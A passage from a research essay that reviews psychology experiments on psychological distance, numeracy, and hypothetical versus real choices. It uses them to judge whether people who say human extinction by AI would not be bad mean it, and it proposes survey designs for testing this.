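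Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to resolve the disagreement. Both teams gave them the original materials and data. They repeated four of the experiments with students in Belgrade, then combined their results with those of the other laboratories. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that distance or abstraction made people judge more strongly, as Eyal and colleagues predicted.

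| What the researchers varied | Belgrade | All laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongs tomorrow or next year | −0.06 (116 people) | −0.07 (210 people) |
| Wrongs from one's own or another's viewpoint | +0.62 (105) | +0.62 (145) |
| Good deeds tomorrow or next year | −0.26 (84) | +0.06 (131) |
| Wrongs after answering "how" or "why" | −0.68 (48) | −0.34 (163) |

Moving an act from tomorrow to next year had no reliable effect on how people judged it. For wrongs, the combined result is still compatible with an effect as large as about a third of a standard deviation towards leniency, or a fifth towards harshness. Taking another person's viewpoint made people harsher, as Eyal and colleagues had found, and answering "why" made them more lenient, as Gong and Medin had found. If distance works by making people think abstractly, these two results should have gone in the same direction.

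The result on viewpoint is the best support for Eyal and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about extinction. The researchers varied the viewpoint from which people judged the acts, not how close they felt to the victims, and most of the acts had no obvious victim. The students in Belgrade also rated cutting up a flag as slightly acceptable on average, and distance can hardly strengthen a principle that people don't hold. Most people hold a principle against killing everybody, but a successionist may care more about one that favours intelligence or happiness.

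A count of published studies gives Eyal and colleagues more support. Mårtensson lists 13 in which abstraction or distance went with stronger moral judgments or more moral behaviour, and only two that found the reverse. But it isn't always clear which side a study belongs on. Mårtensson counts a 2012 paper by Lammers as one of the two exceptions, while Žeželj and Jokić cite it as evidence that abstract thinking makes people judge others more harshly.

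### When the goal seems worth it

Abstraction could also make extinction more acceptable by drawing attention to what people hope to gain from it. Aguilar, Brussino and Fernandez Dols (2013), in *Psychological distance increases uncompromising consequentialism*, argue that distance makes goals more prominent and helps people ignore the immediate effects of pursuing them. In three experiments that increased distance in different ways, participants became more willing to choose options such as killing innocent people to achieve something valuable.

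Aguilar Barriga's doctoral thesis, *Antecedentes psicológicos del consecuencialismo intransigente* (2014), reports seven related experiments. In three of them, distance made people more likely to choose risky plans that might not work. In three others, participants were willing to endorse drastic measures that went against norms as strong as the one against killing loved ones. The measures were meant to "restore justice in the world", a goal she calls absurdly idealised. In the last experiment, people who were thinking abstractly were more certain that their decisions were morally right and more satisfied with them.

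Among these experiments, Aguilar Barriga's most closely resemble the choice a successionist faces, since they combine a vague, splendid goal with terrible harm. They suggest that distance would make extinction more acceptable to someone who thinks AI successors would be valuable. It shouldn't have this effect on someone who thinks the successors would have no value, because they would see no goal to justify the deaths. The last experiment also suggests that distance could have produced a successionist's confidence as well, so that confidence doesn't show that they would still hold the view after a closer look.

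Those experiments differ greatly from extinction, however, because killing some people to bring justice to the world leaves others to enjoy it. Human extinction would leave no human beneficiaries, so a person would have to value the successors for their own sake to see them as a greater good.

Psychological distance isn't always associated with weighing consequences, either. Barque-Duran and Pothos gave people a dilemma about refugees and found that those who answered by following a rule reported the most distance, more than those who weighed the consequences. This doesn't show that distance made them follow the rule, since following a rule may also help people feel detached.

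In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, distance changed what people considered when they judged a man's responsibility for an act, but it didn't make them harsher or more lenient overall. People far from him rated his responsibility at 5.7 if he had acted in pursuit of a further goal and 3.9 if he hadn't. People close to him rated it at 5.0 and 4.2. People judging from a distance might therefore distinguish more sharply between a company that ended humanity on purpose to make way for machines and one that did it by accident. They might blame the first company more, unless they shared its goal.

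*Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes* suggests that findings in this area conflict partly because people have different core values and partly because studies mix up thinking about rules with thinking about consequences. This is plausible, but it makes the theory easy to defend after the fact. If acceptance rises with distance, we can say that people were thinking of the greater good, and if it falls, that they were thinking of the ban on killing. In a fair test, researchers would first ask people how they think of extinction in general terms and whether they value AI successors, and then predict which of them would become more accepting if extinction were set further in the future.

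### Many victims, or one with a name

People can also stay calm about mass death because they are insensitive to numbers. Slovic and his colleagues have found that feelings about deaths don't grow in proportion to how many people die. In a 1997 study, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. The institute and the grant were equally distant in both cases, but the typical respondent thought saving 9,000 people was enough only when that was most of the people at risk.

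If the badness people feel grew with the logarithm of the number of deaths, eight billion deaths would feel only eleven times as bad as eight. Eight deaths are still bad, so insensitivity to numbers can't by itself explain why anyone would call extinction good. It could make extinction seem a risk worth running to someone who weighs a muted sense of the deaths against a vivid idea of the benefits. But if people judge by the proportion who die, as the grant study suggests they partly do, extinction should seem as bad as a catastrophe can be, because everyone would die.

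To separate insensitivity to numbers from the effect of distance, researchers can vary the number of deaths and the date independently. Someone is insensitive to numbers if they judge a million deaths and eight billion almost alike, whether the deaths occur in 2031 or 2300. If they mind eight billion deaths less in 2300 than in 2031, they are responding to distance. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2015) used a similar design to study sacrificial dilemmas with 768 Chinese students. The study varied whether the students were deciding for themselves or advising others, and separately whether the sacrifice would save 5 people or 15.

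People may also feel less for victims who are only statistics than for one they can identify. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and did not find this difference, so this well-known effect may be less reliable than it seemed.

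Rokia lived no closer to the donors than many of the people in the statistics did. A survey on extinction could separate identification from distance in the same way. It could describe an AI that kills everyone in 2300 and tell half the respondents about one victim, a seven-year-old called Amina. If fewer of those respondents accept extinction, the cause is identification, since Amina is as far away as everyone else who dies. If acceptance instead falls when the date moves to 2031 and no victim is named, distance is the better explanation. The student who asked Tomas about Ida changed both identification and distance at once.

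## Whether distance effects are large enough to explain the answers

For construal-level theory to explain why people accept extinction, distance must make them think much more abstractly. If the effect is tiny, it can't have changed many answers, whichever way abstract thinking pushes people. Psychologists have measured the effect in nearly 12,000 people and found it close to zero.

### Tomorrow or next year

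*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that 78 laboratories ran between July 2023 and October 2024. The 11,775 participants came from 27 countries and regions. Half of them were 20 or younger, and most of the laboratories gave them course credit for taking part. Each person took part in one experiment, which tested one kind of distance, and saw either the near or the distant version.

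The researchers measured abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a 1989 questionnaire that offers two descriptions of each everyday activity it lists. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose. The team had earlier tested five measures on computers, and only this one produced the expected difference when people were told outright to think abstractly or concretely.

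To test distance in time, the team repeated a 1998 experiment in which Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of these activities either tomorrow or next year. To test distance in space, the team repeated a 2006 experiment in which Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to a flat either 3 miles away or 3,000 miles away, near Los Angeles. Each laboratory substituted its own cities, so people in Gothenburg imagined moving either to the edge of the city or to Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden.

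The team found no suitable experiments to repeat for social distance and likelihood, so they designed their own. In the social distance experiment, participants imagined somebody else doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who was 26 and shared several of her interests, or about Paul, who was 44 and shared none. In the likelihood experiment, participants imagined helping a friend move house if he got a new job, and his chance of getting it was either 95% or 5%.

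| Distance | Abstract descriptions chosen, near | Abstract descriptions chosen, distant | Original *d* | New *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | – | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | – | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

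The last two columns give *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. People who imagined next year chose, on average, 0.32 more abstract descriptions than people who imagined tomorrow. The standard deviation was about 4, so *d* was 0.08. If *d* were 0.92, as in 1998, the average person imagining next year would think more abstractly than 82% of the people imagining tomorrow. With a *d* of 0.08, the figure is 53%, compared with 50% if the date made no difference.

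Time was the only distance with a reliable effect in the predicted direction, but only five of the 19 activities clearly showed this effect, and five others clearly showed the opposite effect.

A flaw in the questionnaire seems to explain why people described Hannah more abstractly than Paul, a result that looks like a refutation. The questionnaire's abstract descriptions tend to sound better than its concrete ones. For resisting temptation, for example, "showing moral courage" sounds better than "saying no." When Calderon and colleagues had about 600 other people rate the descriptions, they rated the abstract ones much more favorably. Participants seem to have been kinder to people who resembled them and so chose the abstract descriptions for them, which means the score mixed how abstractly they described someone with how kindly. When the researchers estimated what people would have chosen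 if both descriptions had sounded equally good, the effect of social distance vanished (*d* = 0.006). The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12.

Descriptions of extinction have the same problem. "The next stage of evolution" is both more abstract and more flattering than "machines run everything and there are no people left". If more people accept extinction under the first description, they may be responding to the flattery rather than the abstraction.

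### What the theory's defenders say

The journal published a reply from defenders of the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that the project fell short of established standards. They say many participants were inattentive, some weren't native speakers of the language they were tested in, and some translations lost the intended meaning. They also call the distance instructions confusing, weak, or mixed up with how pleasant the descriptions sounded, and say the checks on those instructions tested something else. They reanalysed some of the project's data and ran a new replication, and report that distance in time affected abstraction in both. They also cite other evidence, including recent studies with large samples that were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data.

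They also argue that we should expect the effect because abstract features of an event change less with distance. Marta can be fairly sure that she will want her house to be secure next year, but not that she will have the same lock, or even the same house. It makes sense for her to think about next year in terms that will still apply. This is a good reason for people to have the habit, but we can't tell from it how strong the habit is.

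The complaint about inattention has some basis. After the experiment on time, participants had to pick the date they had been given from a list of six, and 21.5% got it wrong. Some of the others must have guessed correctly, so perhaps a quarter of the participants didn't know the date. If those people showed no effect, they would have reduced the overall effect by a quarter. To reduce it from 0.92 to 0.08, more than nine in ten participants would have had to be unaware of the date. When Calderon and colleagues removed everyone who had answered wrongly, *d* was still 0.08, although the interval now just included zero.

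But a memory question can't show whether a participant imagined anything or only remembered the words "next year". Earlier experimenters seldom reported memory checks, so nobody knows whether their participants paid more attention.

The complaints about language are less convincing. If poor translations had hidden a large effect, it should still have appeared in the laboratories that didn't need a translation, including those in the United States, which had 2,559 participants. The researchers found no sign that the effects differed between countries or languages, or between people tested online and in person.

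The instructions in the experiment on time were probably strong enough, because they used the same contrast between tomorrow and next year that produced a large effect in the original 1998 study. The commentary's criticism of the checks is partly right. To avoid relying on people's memories, the researchers asked participants from the other experiments how distant "something taking place next year" felt. These participants rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (*d* = 0.98), but that doesn't prove that someone imagining brushing their teeth next year felt far away from it.

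The questionnaire is probably the weakest part of the project. It records whether people think about why or how they do something, but according to the theory, distance also makes people use broader categories and attend more to causes than to effects. Brushing one's teeth is also very different from human extinction. People do it every day, so they can picture it in detail no matter how far in the future it is, whereas nobody has seen humanity die out. Distance might have more influence on how people picture something they have never seen. This is a guess, but the project can't rule it out.

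Calderon and colleagues also found an effect of time, so the new replication and the reanalysis don't contradict the main result merely by finding one. The disagreement that matters here is about the size of the effect. Some of these defences also make the theory less useful for explaining surveys. If distance affects only people who read carefully in their own language and imagine the event as instructed, it can't have had much influence on Marta, who was on the thirty-fourth item of sixty and wanted her voucher. The theory would better explain the answers of a philosopher who has spent years thinking about the distant future.

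A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about the design and measurement, but it favors revising the theory as evidence comes in over declaring that it has passed or failed. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* proposes a test in which the same people describe both near and distant events. Comparing people with themselves makes a small effect easier to detect, although participants who see both dates may guess what the researcher is testing.

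### Why the older results were so much larger

The small samples in the older experiments could explain most of the difference. *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project* (Keil, 2020) gives the median sample of earlier studies as 48 people. With 32 participants, as in the 1998 experiment on time, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.72 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.08, an experiment of that size can produce a significant result only if it overestimates the effect by a factor of about nine or more.

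That matters mainly because researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, so the average of the published results is too high. This publication bias also inflates the result of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, unless the analysts correct for it.

The most comprehensive meta-analysis of the theory, by Soderberg and colleagues (2015), found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction and another on the judgments and choices that abstraction is supposed to affect. After they corrected for bias, the low end of their estimate was still a *d* of 0.23. Calderon and colleagues describe a preprint in which Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with newer corrections and put the effect on abstraction near zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should have produced. Such corrections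 rest on assumptions about which studies are missing, and these two disagree. The new experiments don't need a correction, because their average included the laboratories' results whether or not they favoured the theory. That average was nearer to the lower estimate.

If these estimates are about right, a typical earlier experiment had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of detecting the effect of time. An 80% chance would require 4,927 participants.

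Replications have also failed across a broader selection of studies than the two classic experiments, which might have been an unlucky choice. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) picked 20 published studies at random from those that met its criteria and repeated each with two and a half times as many people as the original, 6,513 in all. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, which is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. The audit was a conference presentation, and the details could still turn out to matter, but random selection is a strong point in its favour because nobody can say that the auditors went looking for weak studies.

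An average of up to 0.2 would still allow a small effect, and some findings in this field may well be real. The experiments on moral judgment are closer to the subject of extinction than those on brushing teeth, but *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found no stronger evidence for an effect of distance in time.

### From standard deviations to percentages

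It isn't obvious what a *d* of 0.08 would do to a survey on extinction. To work it out, suppose that people's attitudes to extinction follow a bell curve, from horror at one end to enthusiasm at the other, and that those beyond a certain point call it good. In the American sample of 2022, they were 6.5%. Now suppose that distance shifts the whole curve towards acceptance by *d* standard deviations. The new share is

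Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.065) + *d*)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Φ⁻¹(0.065) is about −1.51. Adding 0.08 gives −1.43, and 7.6% of the curve lies below that. Adding 0.92 gives −0.59, and 28% of the curve lies below that.

The people who answered in 2022 may already have been thinking of extinction as remote. If so, the last column of the table, which has the curve shifted the other way, shows how far acceptance would fall if extinction came closer.

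| Size of the effect | *d* | 6.5% rises to | 6.5% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, new result | 0.04 | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Time, new result | 0.08 | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Time, corrected for pleasant wording | 0.12 | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| Highest average compatible with the audit | 0.20 | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| Space, original result | 0.55 | 17% | 2.0% |
| Time, original result | 0.92 | 28% | 0.7% |

If the original result for time were right, distance could account for nearly everyone who said that extinction would be good, because bringing it closer would leave fewer than one in a hundred saying so. With the new result, most of them would still say it. To explain even half of the 6.5%, distance would need an effect of about 0.33, four times what Calderon and colleagues found for time. Their results for all four distances add up to only 0.16, using the corrected figure for social distance. A survey would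 need more than 17,000 respondents to have a good chance of telling 7.6% from 6.5%.

This assumes that acceptance would change by as much as abstraction did, which could be wrong in several ways. In the theory, distance changes abstraction, which then changes judgment, and effects usually weaken along such a chain. If a shift of one standard deviation in abstraction moved acceptance by half a standard deviation, the effect of time would be 0.04 and acceptance would rise only to 7.0%. Acceptance would instead fall if people thought of extinction in the abstract as the murder of everyone.

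However, distance might change acceptance without making people think more abstractly. They may care less about what happens after they are dead. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could produce the large effects on judgment and behaviour that other researchers have reported. Those large effects may also be exaggerated, as the audit suggests, or some may be real but have a different cause.

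The distances tested may also be too short to show a large effect, since next year is close compared with 2300. But the experiments on likelihood compared 95% with 5%, which is about as wide a gap as possible. Participants felt that difference strongly, but it had almost no effect on their descriptions.

A small average effect can also come from a minority who respond strongly. If 9% of people had the full effect of 0.92 and everyone else had none, the overall effect would be about 0.08. The researchers found little difference between laboratories, but that doesn't rule out such a minority, because laboratories that each tested a similar mix of people would get similar averages. Distance would matter more for the 6.5% than the table implies if the people it affects were also those closest to accepting extinction, and less if those who accept extinction mainly hold firm views.

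### Making a danger seem closer

Climate researchers have often tried to make a remote danger feel near. Campaigners long assumed that people neglect climate change because they think it will happen later and to somebody else, and surveys seemed to support this. In a British survey that Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon published in 2012, people who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But concerned people may read more about climate change and so come to see it as closer, which would produce the same result.

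Experiments can separate the two, but their results have mostly been disappointing. In a 2015 review in *Nature Climate Change*, Brügger and colleagues wrote that studies stressing the nearby effects of climate change had not produced the expected increase in action or support for policies. They argued that stressing nearby effects can work, do nothing or backfire, depending on the person. For example, someone who feels threatened may stop listening.

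In a much larger later test, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared eleven ways of encouraging people to take climate change seriously, with more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. An exercise that made climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it by only 2.3%, which was the largest gain from any of the methods. None of them got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting.

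Making a danger feel closer can therefore change what people say about it a little, at least when they also learn something about how it would affect them. We can't learn much about acceptance from this research, because hardly anyone thinks climate change is good. A person may worry more about a flood after learning when and where it will happen, without having approved of floods before.

It isn't clear that the public thinks the danger from AI is far off. In surveys from 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked Americans how many years it would take to develop various kinds of AI. Excluding those who said it would never happen, the median answer was two years for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and five years for superintelligence (AI far beyond them). Anyone who expected superintelligence by 2028 and extinction soon afterwards was thinking about the near future.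 But people can expect advanced AI soon and extinction much later, or not at all, so a survey needs to ask about both dates.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) shows how to collect such dates. It reports a 2024 survey of a random sample of Swedish adults, 1,026 of whom replied. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to a given development and then, if they thought so, how soon. The choices ran from less than a year to more than 20 years. That range is too short for extinction, since 2050 and 2300 would fall in the same category, but the order of the questions is sensible because it separates people who think something will never happen from people who think it will happen late.

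The closest thing to an experiment on how AI's arrival date affects people's views is about jobs. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025) in March 2024 (ScienceBlog, *Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). They showed people forecasts in which "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060 (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but didn't noticeably change what they wanted the government to do about it, such as retraining workers.

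This looks like more evidence that distance has a weak effect, but the forecasts also didn't change how soon people expected jobs to disappear. Someone who reads that transformative AI will arrive in 2026 and still expects job losses in 2045 didn't believe the early date, so the danger seemed no closer to them. An experiment on extinction could easily fail in the same way. A respondent told to imagine that AI kills everyone in 2031 may treat the date as part of a story, so the researcher would have to ask afterwards how near it felt.

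Another experiment gave more than 10,000 people different accounts of the risks of AI. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, participants were more concerned about present problems, such as job losses, bias and disinformation, than about future threats to humanity. Distance might be the reason, but the present and future problems differ in more than their timing, and participants could have found the present ones more believable.

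None of these studies varied the date of an AI-caused extinction and asked people whether it would be good, bad or permissible. The argument that distance explains those answers therefore relies on experiments on other topics and a general theory whose central effect seems to be very weak.

### Other reasons a description can change an answer

Even if distance hardly makes people think more abstractly, the way a researcher describes extinction can change their answers a great deal. When Schubert and colleagues reminded British participants of the long-term consequences, the rise from 23% to 50% was a shift of about 0.74 on the scale used above. That is nine times the new result for distance in time, and the reminder didn't change when the extinction would happen.

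A description can do the same by mentioning victims, such as Marta's two sons, or by adding vivid detail. A paragraph about empty schools and unburied bodies might horrify people whether it is set in 2031 or in 2300. Tomas, the philosopher who said extinction would be fine, might be able to discuss 2031 calmly as long as the conversation stayed on total well-being. A description of a hospital ward might affect him strongly, even though a date would have very little effect.

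People also fill in details that a question leaves out. Someone who reads "AI replaces humanity in 2300" may assume that the change was gradual and that people agreed to it, since there was so much time. If the date is 2031, they will almost certainly assume a massacre. Acceptance might then be much lower for 2031 because respondents were judging a different event, and their answers about both events could be sincere. A researcher who had changed only the date might mistake this difference for an effect of psychological distance.

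Yudkowsky's observation holds up fairly well against this evidence, because he never relied on construal-level theory. A phrase can remind people of novels and philosophy books no matter what date is attached to it. The weak result for distance does count against a more convenient version of his idea, in which people would stop accepting extinction if they believed it was coming soon.

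## Comparing words with costly choices

Researchers can't offer anyone a real choice about human extinction, so every behavioural test of acceptance uses a substitute. A researcher can give Marta, the bookkeeper who ticked "agree", two dollars to keep or give away, or ask about her pension, but will then learn how Marta feels about two dollars or a pension rather than about extinction.

The substitutes measure different things. If Marta decides where a researcher's money goes, her choice has real consequences but costs her nothing, so it shows what she prefers. If the money is hers, the choice also shows how much she will give up for that preference. If she only imagines an event, her answer is a prediction about herself. Psychologists have compared such predictions with real choices, but those choices involved electric shocks and small sums of money, not extinction.

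### Mice, money and electric shocks

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students only learned this afterwards. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 others who only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press it.

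The students spared more mice when the choice was real, but more of them were also willing to hurt one, so it is hard to say whether they were kinder than hypothetical answers would suggest. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral dilemmas, argues that the result could be a response bias, in which people weigh the options the same way but are readier to act when the situation is real. Many students also doubted the set-up. On average, students were 55% certain that no shock would come, though they still rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7.

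The students had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing a few people to save many. Each extra point of approval on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imagined mouse dilemma and by 1.35 in the real one. Only the result for the imagined mouse dilemma was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

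That went too far. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. They tested the difference and found that it wasn't significant. The real multiplier could plausibly have been anything from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes 2.14. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted in their reply that the study was too small to settle the matter.

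With money involved, people behaved worse than they said they would. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend up to £1 on each of 20 rounds to weaken or stop a painful shock to someone they had just met. They watched the victim's hand react in a video that was presented as live but was a recording. Any money left could be multiplied by up to ten. They kept £12.52 on average, while 26 people who read a short description of the experiment said they would keep only £1.53. The team also asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% expected participants to inflict less harm when the choice was real.

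These two experiments rule out any general claim that people act more kindly than they say they would, or less kindly. The direction seems to depend on which motive gets stronger when the choice becomes real. In a hypothetical choice, the rule against hurting people has its full force and the money has almost none, but a real £20 note is tempting. The students with the mice had nothing to gain either way. If extinction became a real prospect, Marta's fear and her love for her sons would probably take over, and she would take back her "agree". A founder who calls extinction terrible might find that the shares in his company mattered more to him than he had thought.

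FeldmanHall and colleagues also tried three richer versions of the imaginary choice. In the richest, 15 people met the victim, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. The amount they kept was not significantly different from what people kept in the real version. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the £11 gap had clearly shrunk a great deal. This is encouraging for research on extinction, which can only use imaginary choices. Much of the gap between what people say and what they do may come from a lack of detail in the descriptions, which researchers can fix.

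### Real choices are unsteady too

Bostyn and his colleagues later used human victims and real shocks in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. The 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and redirecting it to a third person. According to the paper, answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted what participants did, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants' distance from the potential victims had no significant effect.

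Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. Two thirds of people would still choose the same way twice if about 79% picked the more popular option each time and their second choice had nothing to do with their first, because the chance of switching would be 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or 33%. So even a choice that causes real pain can be as poor a guide to a person's next choice as a questionnaire answer.

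The participants' reasons also varied. One thought that the two people sitting together at least had each other. Another didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim and left it to fate. Someone who saw only what the participants did with the button could not have known these reasons.

What people say can still predict what they do years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) gave new trolley problems to 301 people who had answered imaginary ones four or five years earlier. The new problems had bags of money on the tracks instead of people, and each bag was another participant's $1 bonus, which the trolley would destroy. People who had consistently minimised deaths were more likely to minimise lost bonuses. Those who had failed to pull the lever when it would have saved lives were more likely to let bonuses go to waste. The evidence was fairly strong for the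 first link and weaker for the second. The stakes were small and participants never risked their own bonuses, so the experiment didn't test what they would sacrifice. But it suggests that some of what people say about imaginary deaths reflects a lasting disposition.

### What people say they would pay

Economists have a similar problem when they ask what people would pay for something that has no price, such as cleaner air. The answers are subject to hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the consequences are real. People usually say they would pay more than they actually do.

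Estimates of the bias vary with the method. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35, though a few studies had much higher ratios. Kanya and colleagues (2019) compiled 159 comparisons, in which stated payments were 3.2 times actual ones on a simple average but 1.79 times in the formal meta-analysis. Atozou and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that stated payments were twice actual ones. In the £20 experiment, people who read the description said they would give up £18.47 to spare the victim, and those who faced the choice gave up £7.48. That ratio, about 2.5, is within the range of these estimates.

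The bias seems to be smaller for things people buy for themselves. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020) found an average bias of 21% for consumer goods. Three of the six earlier meta-analyses that Atozou and colleagues reviewed also found less bias for private goods. One of the three, Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), covered 131 studies. Preventing extinction is about as public as a good can be, since nobody could enjoy it alone, so we should expect people to overstate what they would pay for it.

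If Marta's neighbour Piotr says he would give $10 a month to prevent extinction, and people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two, he would probably give about $5, which means he still cares. Hypothetical bias is therefore a reason to discount strong statements against extinction, but not to dismiss them. It tells us less about people who accept extinction, because someone who says she would pay nothing to prevent it hasn't named an amount that could be too high. She might be sounding tougher than she is and understating what she would pay, but studies of willingness to pay are seldom designed to detect that.

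### One act or many

In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed that an attitude predicts behaviour well only if the two are equally specific about the action, its target, the context and the time. This became known as the compatibility principle. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard tested it by following more than 200 women for two years to see whether they used the contraceptive pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the pill, while their attitude to using it themselves during those two years had a correlation of 0.57.

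A general attitude predicts a pattern of behaviour better than it predicts a single act. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured students' attitudes to religion and asked which of 100 religious acts they had performed, such as praying before meals. The correlation between attitudes and single acts averaged about 0.14, but the correlation with the whole set of acts was more than 0.6. Each act also has its own causes, such as whether one's family says grace, and these tend to cancel out over many acts.

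The gain from adding tests is easy to calculate. If an attitude has a correlation of *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts have a correlation of *s* with one another, the correlation between the attitude and the total is

*kr* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*s*)

If accepting extinction correlates at 0.2 with each of several acts, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with one another, then accepting extinction would correlate at 0.38 with five acts combined and at 0.53 with twenty.

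"Human extinction would not be bad" expresses a very general attitude. It mentions no action, place or date, so we should expect it to have little connection with any single thing Marta does. A $2 gift to a charity that tries to prevent extinction wouldn't show that she doesn't mean it. It would be better evidence if her gifts, votes, conversations and advice to her sons all favored preventing extinction.

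### Tests a researcher could use

At the end of a survey, a researcher could let people keep their $2 payment, give it to a group that works to prevent human extinction, or give it to one that promotes AI succession. Or she could tell each respondent that she will give $5 to the prevention group unless the respondent pays 50 cents to stop her. Of the people who accept extinction, only those who think it would be good have a reason to pay.

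Most people will probably keep their $2, for many possible reasons besides accepting extinction. They may need the money, distrust charities, or think homelessness is more urgent, as many people do when they see a list of social problems. To test this, the researcher could make the same offer for guide dogs. If Marta keeps her $2 then too, she is probably just careful with money.

A gift of $5 is also a mild test because it takes nothing away from anyone. Colman, Gold and Pulford noted in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had studied real trolley-like choices before the mouse experiment. In one of their studies, participants affected how charity meals for children were distributed. Bostyn and Roets replied that no child could end up worse off than without the experiment, and that the effects came weeks later on another continent. Cancelling a gift to an extinction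 charity would be even further from harming anybody.

Publicly signing a statement that human extinction would not be bad can damage a person's reputation. Someone who sincerely holds that view should be willing to sign if they can withstand the reaction. But a person who refuses may just be afraid of how their employer or family would respond, and a person who signs may enjoy shocking people or belong to a group that admires boldness. A signature is better evidence of sincerity when the signer's friends and colleagues would disapprove, although some people enjoy disapproval.

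Personal risk is a good test for people who say that extinction is a risk worth running. Suppose a man says he would accept a 5% chance of extinction within his lifetime in return for a cure for every disease. He would then be accepting a 5% chance of dying early himself. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at about $13 million, based largely on the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs. At that rate, people want about $13,000 to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and would want $650,000 to accept a 5% chance. They would probably want much more, because the rate comes from small risks. If the man won't cycle to work because of the lorries, we can ask why he would accept a far greater danger. He may have a good answer, since cycling doesn't offer a benefit comparable to curing every disease.

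Someone's willingness to risk their own life doesn't show that they would be willing, or right, to risk other people's. A mountaineer, for example, accepts risks that he would never impose on a child. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants imagined trading money for painful shocks. They chose less money and fewer shocks in 46% of trials when a stranger would get the shocks, and in 37% when they would get the shocks themselves.

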